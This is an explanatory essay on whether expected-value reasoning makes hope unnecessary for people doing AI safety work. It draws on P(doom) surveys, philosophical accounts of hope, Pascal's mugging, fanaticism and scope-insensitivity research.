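# Whether expected-value reasoning makes hope redundant for AI safety work

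## What the dispute is about, and what "redundant" could mean

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The worst outcomes it considers are human extinction or something comparably bad, such as people permanently losing the ability to decide their own future. Some people in the field think such an outcome is probable but work to prevent it anyway. Some of them say they don't need hope, because so much is at stake that even a tiny chance of helping is worth spending a career on. Others object that this kind of calculation doesn't motivate people, or that hope gives a person something the calculation leaves out.

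A researcher might put the chance that humanity survives advanced AI at 10 percent and think her own work helps a little. She doesn't expect things to turn out well, and she spends no time imagining that they will. The dispute is about whether she needs hope to keep working, or whether hope is unnecessary because she already has good reasons to continue.

Real people have this problem. Akash raised it in *fighting without hope* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money. One reader replied that many of them could use new "tips, tricks, and mind-hacks" for staying motivated in the face of despair. Another offered a personal routine of continually nudging your life back towards whatever you were fighting for and, when despair rises, remembering that nobody knows anything and that "we may as well give it a jolly good go". This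 reader admitted that the method was idiosyncratic, had taken a few years, and was based on a sample of one. Both readers seem to have already had an argument that the work is worth doing, and wanted help acting on it rather than a better argument.

### Expected value and two small numbers

The argument in question is about expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a charity can pay for a clinic that will certainly save 50 lives, or for a vaccine trial with a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 90 percent chance of saving none. The clinic's expected value is 50 lives, and the trial's is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100 lives. A donor who goes by expected value pays for the trial, even though she knows it will probably fail. She needn't feel good about its chances or believe that it will work.

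Applied to AI, the calculation involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The researcher's 10 percent is her estimate of the chance that humanity survives. Her marginal contribution is the amount by which her own work changes that chance, and it is far smaller. If humanity's chance is 10 percent without her and 10.0001 percent with her, her work raises it by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 lives in expectation, a lot for one career, even without counting future generations.

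The 10 percent doesn't affect the result. If she had thought survival 90 percent likely, and her work enough to make it 90.0001 percent, the answer would again be 8,000. "We probably won't make it" and "I probably won't make a difference" are separate reasons for pessimism. An optimist who thinks capable colleagues are handling the problem well may have good reason to think her own work adds almost nothing, while a strong pessimist may think hers adds an unusual amount because so few others are trying. The chance of survival does limit what a person can contribute in the extreme case where survival is impossible whatever anyone does, because then nobody's work can make it more likely.

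A researcher might hope that humanity survives, or that her own project turns out to matter, and she can have one of these hopes while despairing of the other.

### How low the odds are, according to whom

Not everyone who knows about AI shares the researcher's expectation of disaster. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the two ends of the range of estimates for "P(doom)", the field's slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of the machine learning methods behind today's systems, thinks it is effectively zero.

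Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can take a risk seriously and still think that others exaggerate it. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 3.57 among engineers and researchers in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers.

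These numbers have limits. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten answered. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and the answers predate nearly two years of fast progress in AI. Field also found that the people who knew least about AI safety concepts worried least. This might be because the arguments convince those who hear them, or because people who already worry are more likely to read the arguments. Respondents rated their agreement with statements and did not give probabilities. For those, Field cites the much larger AI Impacts survey of authors at a leading machine learning conference, in which roughly 40 percent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent.

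*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, offers a simple model of how informed people end up so far apart. In it, humanity could survive in four ways. Scientific obstacles may prevent extremely powerful AI from ever being built. The world may ban it. It may be built but have goals that leave humans alone. Or people may become able to detect and disable any system that aims to destroy them. Doom requires all four safeguards to fail, so its probability is the product of four failure probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. Modest differences in these estimates therefore multiply into enormous differences in the probability of doom.

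| Chance that each safeguard holds, given that the earlier ones failed | Probability of doom | Odds of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| 10% | 65.61% | 34.39% |
| 2.6% | about 90% | about 10% |
| 0.25% | about 99% | about 1% |

The top three rows come from Cappelen and colleagues, and the bottom two apply the same formula to the researcher's view and to Yampolskiy's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly write that their strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times likelier than their pessimist does. That is the ratio of the two probabilities of doom, while the two estimates of survival differ by a factor of about three. Even their pessimist gives humanity a better than one-in-three chance of survival. To get down to 1 percent, someone must give each of four quite different safeguards about one chance in 400 of working. People do hold that view, but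 it takes great confidence on four separate questions.

Estimates also vary because people define doom differently. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom, which others may not.

### Hope without optimism

Whether a person who puts survival at 10 percent hopes for it depends on what hoping is. On what philosophers call the standard account, to hope for something is to want it and to believe it possible but not certain. *Hope*, Rioux's survey of recent philosophical work on the subject, traces this idea to early modern writers such as Hobbes and Hume. Much of the evidence for it is that certain sentences sound wrong, such as "I hope it rains, but I'd like it to stay dry" and "I hope the train was on time, and I know that it was". This suggests that hope includes a desire and excludes knowledge.

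The standard account of hope sets no minimum probability for the hoped-for outcome, which separates hope from optimism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) describes optimism as wanting an outcome and believing it more likely than not, or at least likelier than the evidence leads other people to believe. Someone with a grave illness can hope for a miraculous cure without expecting one. The researcher does not think survival likely, so she is not an optimist in the first sense. Whether she is one in the second sense depends on whom she is compared with, though she would count as one next to Yampolskiy.

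Many philosophers think the standard account leaves something out, and their favourite case comes from a 2014 book by Adrienne Martin. Alan and Bess have terminal cancer and have enrolled in an early trial of an experimental drug. They want a cure equally strongly, and both know that the drug has less than a 1 percent chance of working. Bess's hope that she will be the lucky one keeps her going, while Alan dwells on how slim his chances are. Since their desires and beliefs match, they hope equally on the standard account, yet Bess seems to have much more hope than Alan.

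Bess has substantial hope, which Alan lacks. This kind of hope goes beyond wanting something and thinking it possible, and shapes a person's attention, feelings, plans or resolve. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of. Martin proposes that Bess treats her small chance as licence for hopeful activities, such as planning around a cure, fantasizing about it and looking forward to it, while Alan knows the same odds but doesn't treat them that way. Bovens (2021), in *Hope*, thinks that substantial hope also requires mental imagery, so that a person who hopes pictures what it would be like if the thing came true. Meirav thinks that hopeful people see whatever lies outside their control as working in their favour.

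None of these proposals is generally accepted, and the objections to them are good. Some hopes shape a person's thoughts without the person's permission, which is a problem for Martin's proposal. Rioux describes a spectator at a car race who hopes to see a crash and is ashamed of it, and people who hope to get back together with an abusive former partner. The imagery proposal faces a different objection. On an influential view of desire, wanting something already involves dwelling on it and imagining it. If so, Alan and Bess, who dwell on such different things, may not want the cure equally after all, and the example doesn't refute the standard account. The philosopher Michael Milona defends the standard account in another way. He suggests that Bess's desire rests on her belief that a cure is possible, whereas Alan's rests on a belief that he won't get one. Rioux objects that a person can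 despair of something without having concluded that it won't happen.

The outcome of this debate matters less for AI safety workers than one might expect. All parties accept that Alan and Bess differ, and they argue over whether the difference is an extra ingredient or lies in their desires. Even if it lies in their desires, it isn't part of the researcher's calculation, because the calculation uses her judgement of how good survival would be, and that judgement can stay the same while her desire weakens.

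It is also not obvious that either patient is making a mistake. Martin thinks that once they have the odds right, their attitudes can be judged only on practical grounds. Bess may need her hope to hold her life together, while Alan may need his energy to prepare for death. Milona and Katie Stockdale grant that a cure is worth hoping for, but they think a hope as big as Bess's is overblown because odds under 1 percent are not encouraging. Rioux doubts that this criticism means more than that such a hope would often do the hoper little good. Either way, the criticism is different from redundancy, because a critic who calls the researcher's hope overblown thinks it gets something wrong, while one who calls it redundant may think it harmless.

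### What a person could mean by not needing hope

The researcher works on AI safety because she thinks survival is possible and would be very good. If judging it very good includes wanting it, she meets both conditions of the standard account, so she already hopes, even if she says she doesn't. A colleague who does the job for the salary, or because the mathematics is interesting, might not hope for survival. The researcher's calculation also depends on this thin sort of hope. If she thought survival impossible, she couldn't expect her work to make it more likely, and if she saw no value in survival, making it more likely would have no expected value for her.

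"I don't need hope" is therefore false if it means hope in the standard sense. If it means substantial hope, the claim is serious and has some support, since Alan enrolled in the same long-shot trial as Bess, possibly for the same reasons. But enrolling is a single decision, while a researcher has to make the same decision again every day.

Why would anyone want more than Alan has? Katja Grace, now known for her surveys of AI researchers, asked roughly this in about 2009 or 2010, in a short post called "What is hope?". She observed that a failed hope brings misery, while an equally likely and desirable outcome that nobody hoped for can fail to arrive without causing distress. Failed goals bring misery too, but goals make up for it because people try harder when more is at stake, which makes success more likely. Hoping harder doesn't make success more likely, so hopes looked to her like outcomes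 that people cheer for from the sidelines. She asked why we shouldn't skip them and have a smooth utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how good it is and has no special point at which elation or misery sets in.

Grace ended her post with questions, including whether hope is only a side effect of having goals. In *Novel opinions*, an index of ideas from her blog, she writes that she feels hopeful "but I don't know what that is". The post is now listed on *Hope*, a topic page on LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better. The page's editors warn that clutching at a hope may be disastrous and that one should be ready to admit defeat.

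Grace's puzzle depends on the premise that hoping harder never makes success more likely. That is true for a spectator but doubtful for someone who does the work herself, because hope might make her do more of it or do it for longer. The researcher is close to a spectator of humanity's survival, since she has only a one-in-a-million effect on it, but her effort strongly affects whether her own project succeeds.

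Substantial hope might do at least four things that justify its drawbacks. Calling it redundant means denying that it does one or more of them. These denials are separate claims, so evidence for one may not support another.

One claim, which can be called the reasons reading, is that hope adds no reason to act. A researcher's reasons for doing her work might include how good survival would be, how much she can change the odds, and what she is skilled at. On the reasons reading, her hope that we survive doesn't add to these, because her values and her credences (the probabilities she gives to the relevant claims) already cover whatever it might add. Rioux reports that one group of philosophers holds something close to this, that hope justifies action in the same way as desire and no further. Claudia Blöser and Titus Stahl argue instead that treating some small chances as reasons for hopeful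 activities can be part of who a person is, and valuable for that, even when it serves no further end.

The motivation reading is the psychological claim that people can take up AI safety work and stick with it without hope. This can be false even if the reasons reading is true, because people might need hope to keep working even if it gives them no reason to work, just as a marathon runner needs water to finish even though it gives her no reason to run. The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun argues that beliefs and desires don't fully settle what people do, because people also act on a general sense of what the future holds. People who despair sense that they will fail, so their efforts start to seem wasted and they lose motivation. If Calhoun is right, the researcher could accept her entire calculation and still stop working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if hope moves people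 without contributing to their reasoning, one may suspect that it distorts their judgement, which is an uncomfortable consequence for those who defend hope.

The motivation reading may also be true of some people and false of others. A researcher who says she works perfectly well without hope could be right about herself but give her students bad advice. Hope might be replaceable without being useless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, proposed in 2022 that his colleagues work towards a more dignified death for humanity. If such an aim motivates people as well as hope does, they can do without hope, but they still need something besides the expected-value calculation.

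On the choice reading, hope never changes which option is rational. Suppose the researcher has two job offers. The first is certain to add one in a million to the odds of survival. The second has one chance in a thousand of adding 0.9 in a thousand, and otherwise adds nothing. The second job's expected contribution is 0.9 in a million, so by expected value she should take the first. On this reading, her hope that the second job will succeed cannot make it rational to take it, because her values and credences alone determine the ranking. Someone who rejects this reading thinks that two people could agree on every value and credence, choose differently because one of them hopes, and both be rational.

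This differs from the reasons reading. Hope could add a reason that is too weak to alter the ranking. It could also add no reason but change how much weight a person gives to the best outcomes compared with the worst.

On the final reading, the commitment reading, hope is redundant because expected value can hold people to any course that hope can. Suppose the researcher starts a five-year project. Every month brings news: an experiment fails, or a company releases a much stronger model than she had thought possible. If she goes by expected value alone, she can redo the calculation each time and leave as soon as anything else looks slightly better. A defender of the calculation can reply that people who keep abandoning projects achieve little, so a policy of staying also has a high expected value, and she can adopt it for that reason. It is unclear whether she would keep to that policy in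 a month when the calculation favors leaving, or whether doing so would take a different kind of resolve, such as the one the philosopher Philip Pettit identifies with substantial hope.

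## The argument that expected value is reason enough

A researcher who expects disaster and keeps working anyway can defend herself with an argument in five steps:

1. Humanity's survival is immensely valuable.
2. Her work makes survival more likely.
3. The value of survival, multiplied by the amount she adds to its probability, comes to more than the expected value of anything else she could do.
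4. People should do whatever has the highest expected value.
5. Seeing all this is enough to move her.

Hope appears in none of these steps. Suppose her whole career adds one in ten million to the probability of survival, a tenth of the contribution in the earlier example. With about eight billion people alive, that is still 800 lives saved in expectation. She will almost certainly save nobody, since only one such career in ten million would make the difference, but as with the vaccine trial, this is not an objection to the argument.

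It is hard to dispute that survival is valuable if we count only people now alive, since nearly all of them would rather not die in a catastrophe. Counting future generations makes the stakes far larger but also less certain, because their lives might be miserable.

### Small chances that people already accept

Election campaigns offer a comparison for anyone who finds it absurd to spend a career on one chance in ten million. In a passage quoted in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Rob Wiblin puts the chance that a campaign volunteer swings a US presidential election between one in 100,000 and one in ten million. Some people say volunteering isn't worthwhile because the candidates are too alike or the chance is too small, but Wiblin has never heard anyone object in principle to counting a small chance of a large effect.

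Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), gives more examples of precautions against unlikely disasters that most people consider prudent. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash less than once in a million flights. Pilots still rehearse for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. The chance that a planet-killing asteroid hits Earth in a given century is between one in a million and one in ten million, but astronomers look for such asteroids.

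Seat belts are a more everyday example. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, puts the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive at about one in a million, and estimates that wearing a belt for a single mile lowers the risk by about one in a billion. Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* gives the chance of a serious crash on a short trip as one in a hundred million and still recommends the belt. Greaves and MacAskill suspect that this tiny reduction in risk isn't why people buckle up for a mile, and they are probably right. Someone who drives 500,000 miles in her life runs a total risk of about one in a thousand, and the habit of wearing a belt addresses all of it, but a researcher has only one career and can't add up small chances over many repetitions in the same way.

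But the researcher has colleagues. Lewis points out that almost any sensible precaution, including looking both ways before crossing the road, looks pointless if it is divided into small enough parts. If the rule is to ignore chances below one in a million, each of ten researchers like her should quit, even though the ten together add one in a million and should carry on. A rule is hard to take seriously when its result depends on whether one counts people or teams.

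A reader pointed out a bigger weakness in the comparison in a comment on Lewis's post. Well-understood models support the estimated chance of casting a decisive vote, and long astronomical records support the asteroid figures. Other tiny probabilities are more or less made up, and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis's answer is to shrink such estimates according to how uncertain they are, then take the result at face value. So the election example shows that a one-in-ten-million chance can be worth acting on, but not that the researcher's own chance is anywhere near that.

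### Where a number like one in ten million comes from

Some people have tried to calculate the expected value of AI safety work. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, starts from the years of life that would be lost to extinction. Its cautious version puts extinction 30 years away, gives the whole field a 1 percent chance of cutting the risk by 1 percent, and divides the benefit among 10,000 researchers, so each saves 830 years of life in expectation. Its middle version puts extinction ten years away, gives the field a 50 percent chance of cutting the risk by 5 percent, and divides the benefit among 2,500 researchers, so each saves five million years. The second estimate is about 6,000 times the first, though neither set of inputs is unreasonable.

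*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, from the same month, used a risk figure of 0.75 percent. In May its author added a note that the figure should have been 25 percent, and admitted not knowing where the smaller number had come from. An error by a factor of 33 matters a great deal to someone choosing between two careers, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether safety work does a lot of good.

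Dividing the field's achievement by the number of people in it also gives the average contribution, but only what one more researcher would add matters to a person deciding whether to join. As a comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* explains, 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have, so one more researcher adds less than the average.

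Estimating a researcher's marginal contribution has become harder in 2026, because AI systems do a growing share of research. If a model will be able to run her experiments next year, she only adds getting the results a year sooner. If she directs a hundred AI agents, her judgement about what they should work on might matter more than a lifetime of her own experiments would have. It's also unclear how many workers to divide the credit among when many of them are programs. She probably can't know her marginal contribution to within a factor of ten.

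She might also be making things worse. The journalist Dylan Matthews objected that working on the problem seems to require more AI research, which could itself cause the disaster. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* replies that people can also work on politics, strategy and forecasting, and can try to advance safety techniques faster than raw capability. Still, one commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* says the hard part is "having the sign of your impact be positive".

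Suppose her work has a 1 in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 0.9 in a million chance of causing it. The difference is one in ten million, which gives the expected gain of 800 lives. If the chance of causing it is really 1.1 in a million, the result is an expected loss of 800 lives, and nobody can estimate the chance precisely enough to tell 0.9 from 1.1 in a million.

Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to insist that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems right for the field as a whole, but it doesn't follow that any particular project is more likely to help than harm. If a researcher thinks help and harm are equally likely and equally large, her project has an expected value of zero. If she can only narrow her estimate to a range from harmful to helpful, she can't use expected value to decide whether the project is worth doing.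 Hoping that the project does good won't fix either problem. She would do better to investigate further or switch to a project whose effects are easier to predict.

### What falling odds do to the value of the work

The expected-value calculation doesn't depend on the odds of survival once the researcher's marginal contribution is fixed. But the odds may affect how large that contribution is. In one plausible model, a given amount of good work multiplies the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of doom by a given factor. If the chance of survival starts at 50 percent, doubling the ratio from 1:1 to 2:1 raises that chance to 66.7 percent, a gain of 16.7 percentage points. If it starts at 1 percent, doubling the ratio from 1:99 to 2:99 raises it to 1.98 percent, a gain of only 0.98 points.

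| Odds of survival | After doubling the ratio | Gain in points | Lives expected from the researcher's career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 800 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 2,200 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 800 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 88 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 9 |

The last column assumes that her career produces the same small increase in the log-odds of survival at every level, chosen so that it adds one in ten million to the chance of survival when that chance is 10 percent. For a small increase, the gain in probability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of survival. Below 10 percent, the gain falls almost in proportion to *p*. (Log-odds count every doubling of the odds equally, so a pessimist's efforts look better on that scale.) Someone whose estimate drops from 10 percent to 0.1 percent has lost about 99 percent of the expected benefit of her work, unless something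 else makes up for it. For example, so few people might work on the problem in the bleaker world that each of them has a larger effect.

It also matters why she says 10 percent. She might think the outcome depends on what people do now. Or she might be about 90 percent sure that humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, and fairly sure that things will go well if it isn't. In the second case, people can do very little to change the outcome. Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go, discusses this distinction in *Is Flourishing Predetermined?*. The essay is about whether humanity flourishes, which is more than surviving, and it concludes that allowing for this kind of uncertainty makes work on flourishing look about half as promising.

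The loss can be much greater than half. Suppose the researcher assigns a 90 percent probability to a world where the chance of survival is 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent probability to a world where it is 99.1 percent. Her overall estimate is still 10 percent. Doubling the ratio of survival to non-survival in both worlds would raise that estimate by about 0.13 points, compared with 8.2 points if the chance of survival were 10 percent in both.

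### Whether the effort should go elsewhere

The argument works only if safety work beats the alternatives, and the standard alternative is malaria nets. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Hayden Wilkinson, 2022) cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents a young child's death for about every $3,710 it receives. At that price, saving 800 lives would cost about $3 million, more than most people could give away over a career. Saving the 88 lives in the 1 percent row would cost about $330,000, and saving the nine in the bottom row about $33,000.

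So if the odds are poor enough, expected value does favor putting effort elsewhere. A well-paid engineer who puts survival at 1 percent might do as much good for people now alive by keeping her job and donating as by working on AI safety. Low odds also reduce the value of malaria nets, since a child saved today may die in the catastrophe. But if the catastrophe is ten years away, the child still gets those ten years, whereas safety work would have no value if doom were certain.

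Greaves and MacAskill suggest, as a cautious estimate, that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Counting only people now alive, that is an expected 80,000 lives saved at $12,500 each, more than three times the cost of saving a life with malaria nets. Their argument counts future generations, and on these cautious numbers the spending does more good than malaria nets only if it does.

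*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* offers a benchmark that doesn't require assigning a value to the future. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, and together they have a lot of influence over what happens to humanity. If a safety career has a chance much lower than one in ten billion of making the difference, a person can probably use her share of that influence better in some other way. The researcher's chance of one in ten million is a thousand times higher than this benchmark, if her estimate is right.

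A person who cares about the far future could also try to make it better rather than more likely. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* treats the value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good things will be if it does. It argues that a surviving humanity will probably achieve only a small fraction of what it could, so more is at stake in flourishing than in survival. Forethought's *Better Futures* adds that working on survival alone is very unlikely to be the best course. However, pessimism about survival gives no special reason to switch to flourishing. Work on flourishing does good only if humanity survives, so if the chance of survival is 10 percent, there is a 90 percent chance that the work achieves nothing. As the chance of survival approaches zero, the expected benefits of both kinds of work shrink together, so pessimism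 favours work whose benefits arrive before the catastrophe.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Much of the philosophical criticism targets the rule that people should do whatever has the highest expected value. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and says that something unimaginably bad will happen if you refuse. He is almost certainly lying, but he can make the threat as large as he likes, and once it is large enough, paying him has the higher expected value. *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* gives a similar example, in which a potion will almost certainly kill you immediately but has one chance in a billion of giving you a happy life of a trillion years. Drinking it gives you an expected thousand years of happy life, but most people would still refuse.

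Matthews thought that AI safety relied on this kind of reasoning. At a conference for effective altruists, people told him that reducing AI risk would matter enormously even if the chance of success was tiny, which is the mugger's argument. Yudkowsky, who invented the mugging, presented it as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice.

The researcher's argument differs from the mugger's because her stakes are limited, whereas he can raise his offer whenever his victim hesitates. With eight billion lives to save, a chance below one in eight billion amounts to less than one expected life saved, so the argument becomes weak. Lewis suggests one in ten billion as a reasonable example of a probability low enough to worry about, and the researcher's chance is a thousand times higher. But Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a donor who gives $10,000 might lower the risk of extinction by one in ten billion,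 and they accept that the worry could apply to that donor even if it doesn't apply to society as a whole.

Once future generations count, the value at stake has no upper limit. Wilkinson defines "fanaticism" as the view that a chance of a prize, however tiny, is better than any certain benefit, however large, if the prize is big enough. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria or to fund research into running happy minds on an exotic form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research has perhaps one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that his intuition is against funding the research, but he argues that funding it is the better choice.

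One of Wilkinson's arguments uses a series of small trades. A 99.9999 percent chance of saving ten billion lives looks better than saving one life for certain. Each further trade gives up a millionth of the remaining probability for a vastly bigger prize. After about 16 million trades, the chance of success is down to one in ten million. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than saving one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion, a person must say that at some point no prize, however large, would make up for losing a millionth of the probability. Wilkinson grants that some people will accept that there is such a point.

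Another of Wilkinson's arguments is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone avoids fanaticism by holding that each additional good life matters less the more good lives there are. How big a risk she should take to save many people then depends on how many good lives there have already been, including those in ancient Egypt. She might have to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity, even though nothing she does can affect the people who lived there. He argues that every way of rejecting fanaticism has implications at least this strange.

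Wilkinson's weakest reply is to the philosopher Bradley Monton, who argues that people live only once and make too few decisions for long shots to average out. Wilkinson answers that so many people make moral decisions that long shots pay off across all of them. That is true of thousands of unrelated gambles, but AI safety researchers are all betting on one event, and if humanity dies out, no success elsewhere makes up for the loss. Monton's objection therefore still has some force for AI safety work. It may attract people to rival theories such as Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which allows rational people to differ in how much weight they give to the best and worst outcomes.

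### When the future has no expected value

Some gambles have no expected value, because the sum that defines it has no definite answer. In the Pasadena game, you toss a coin until it lands heads. You win 2 if that happens on the first toss, lose 2 if it happens on the second, win 8/3 on the third, lose 4 on the fourth, and so on. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... Added in that order, the running total approaches about 0.69, but the same terms can be rearranged to add up to any number. No order is the correct one, so the game has no expected value.

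In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), Wilkinson argues that the future may have no defined expected value for anyone who adds up the value of all lives and counts them equally, no matter when they occur. He imagines life spreading into clusters so far apart that no disaster can reach them all, with each cluster at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. The total amount of life could then reach almost any size, and could be good or bad on the whole. Enormous totals are unlikely, but their probability doesn't fall fast enough to offset their size. The good outcomes therefore contribute an infinite amount to the expected value and the bad ones an infinite negative amount, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

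Even a tiny credence in this model leaves the expected value of every choice a person makes undefined. By expected value alone, preventing extinction would then be no better than doing nothing. Choosing Sugar Puffs for breakfast wouldn't even count as equal to choosing Frosties when both lead to exactly the same prospects.

Wilkinson thinks this absurd and repairs the theory. He removes equal small amounts of probability from the best and worst ends, calculates the expected value of what remains, and takes the limit as the amounts removed approach zero. A slight extension covers harder cases by comparing two options at a time. On the repaired theory, reducing the risk of extinction is an improvement if the prospects for the future favour good lives over misery, makes no difference if the two balance exactly, and is a mistake if the prospects favour misery. Wilkinson is fairly optimistic,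 because later civilizations seem likelier to try to make their descendants happy than to make them miserable. But the repaired theory also implies that the slightest increase in the chance of a good future outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now, so the problem of fanaticism returns.

The researcher can avoid this problem by counting only people alive now, whose number is finite and known. Safety work may then have less expected value than malaria nets if her odds or her contribution are low. If she counts all future generations, safety work has far more expected value than malaria nets, but she needs a repaired version of expected value theory and some confidence that the future will be worth having.

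### From the calculation to the work

If the expected-value calculation favours her doing the work, she has sufficient reason to do it, and substantial hope played no part in establishing that reason. This largely vindicates the reasons reading, on which hope adds no reason to act. If being hopeful would make her work better, she has a reason to cultivate hope, but that benefit belongs in the calculation too, as part of her marginal contribution. Blöser and Stahl's idea that hoping can be valuable as part of who a person is may still hold, but it looks more like a reason to hope than a reason to do safety research. If the calculation doesn't favour the work, or nobody can carry it out, hope doesn't justify her acting as if the result had been favourable.

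The weakest of the five claims is the psychological one, that seeing all this is enough to move her. A calculation moves only someone who already cares about its result. In a LessWrong discussion, one person who does alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals people want them to have, wrote that utilitarianism and actual human values are "in different galaxies". This person wouldn't accept a year of torture for an astronomically small increase in the chance of a good future, and might have given up alignment research at odds as low as Yudkowsky's. The commenter doesn't value the total in the way the calculation requires, which isn't a mistake in arithmetic.

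Even people who do care may find that caring isn't enough. *Solemn Courage* (2026), a LessWrong essay about writing in the face of possible extinction, insists that outcomes matter but doesn't treat them as the source of motivation. Present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate burdens and rewards, can also keep a person from doing what she agrees is best. Someone else in the LessWrong discussion told the alignment researcher that ten planets of thriving civilizations would easily be worth a year of torture, and that anyone who lacked the resolve could take a pill that supplied it. The alignment researcher doubted that this person would take it. But a person who needs such a pill has already accepted the calculation without being moved by it.

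## Why people who accept the calculation may still not act on it

Suppose the researcher agrees that a one-in-ten-million chance of saving eight billion people is worth as much as saving 800 people for certain, and thinks that nothing else she could do would achieve more. She may still read the news instead of finishing her experiment. Psychologists, economists and philosophers explain this kind of failure in different ways, and hope would help with some of the causes more than with others.

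### Feelings that don't grow with the numbers

In an expected-value calculation, a stake a thousand times larger makes up for a probability a thousand times smaller. For their feelings to match the calculation, people would have to care a thousand times more about the larger stake. They generally don't, which psychologists call scope insensitivity.

The best-known evidence comes from research that Exxon paid for after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. The company hired a research group to examine contingent valuation, the method of asking people what they would pay to protect something that nobody buys or sells. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked people at two shopping malls what they would pay for wire nets over ponds of waste oil, where migrating ducks and geese die. Each person read one of three versions, which differed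 only in how many birds the nets would save.

| Bird deaths prevented each year | Answers | Mean offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

In a second experiment, people offered an average of $144 for response centres that would deal only with small oil spills, and $95 for centres that would deal with both small and large ones. When other participants were asked only to accept or refuse a stated price, the estimated average was higher for the centres that covered both, as it should be, at $342 compared with $239, but the difference was not statistically significant.

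Desvousges and colleagues concluded that the answers failed a basic test of validity. Exxon had an interest in that conclusion, because such surveys could affect how much it paid in damages, though one member of the group later wrote that the company put no pressure on them. The answers are also a poor measure of feeling. Someone who offers $80 to save 2,000 birds may care far more about saving 200,000 but not have $8,000 to spare.

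Later results are mixed. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson counted more than 30 tests that asked separate groups of people about different quantities. He was replying to critics who thought hardly any existed beyond Exxon's and those of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked people about preventing oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and their main analysis was inconclusive.

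Charitable giving looks less sensitive to numbers. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) reports tests of a technique for making donors attend to numbers. A fundraiser first asks what they would give to help one person, then what they would give to help a whole group. Across four studies with 2,045 participants, the technique produced a one-off increase in offers, but offers for the group did not grow with its size. In a fifth study, 537 people answered contingent valuation questions instead, and their answers did grow with size.

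Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Scope Insensitivity* made the idea familiar to people who worry about AI. In one of its examples, people would pay only four times as much ($15.23 instead of $3.78) to avoid a risk of death from chlorinated drinking water when the stated risk was about 600 times higher. Purely as an illustration, if feelings always grew at this rate, eight billion lives would feel about 140 times as important as one. With a one-in-ten-million chance of saving them, the researcher's career would feel about one seventy-thousandth as important as saving a single person, although by her own calculation it is equivalent to saving 800 people.

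This illustration assumes that her feelings follow the probability exactly but barely respond to the number of lives. In practice, they may be equally insensitive to both. Someone who can't feel the difference between eight million deaths and eight billion may not feel the difference between one chance in a thousand and one in ten million either. Her motivation would then have little to do with the probability multiplied by the number of lives, and could be too strong as easily as too weak.

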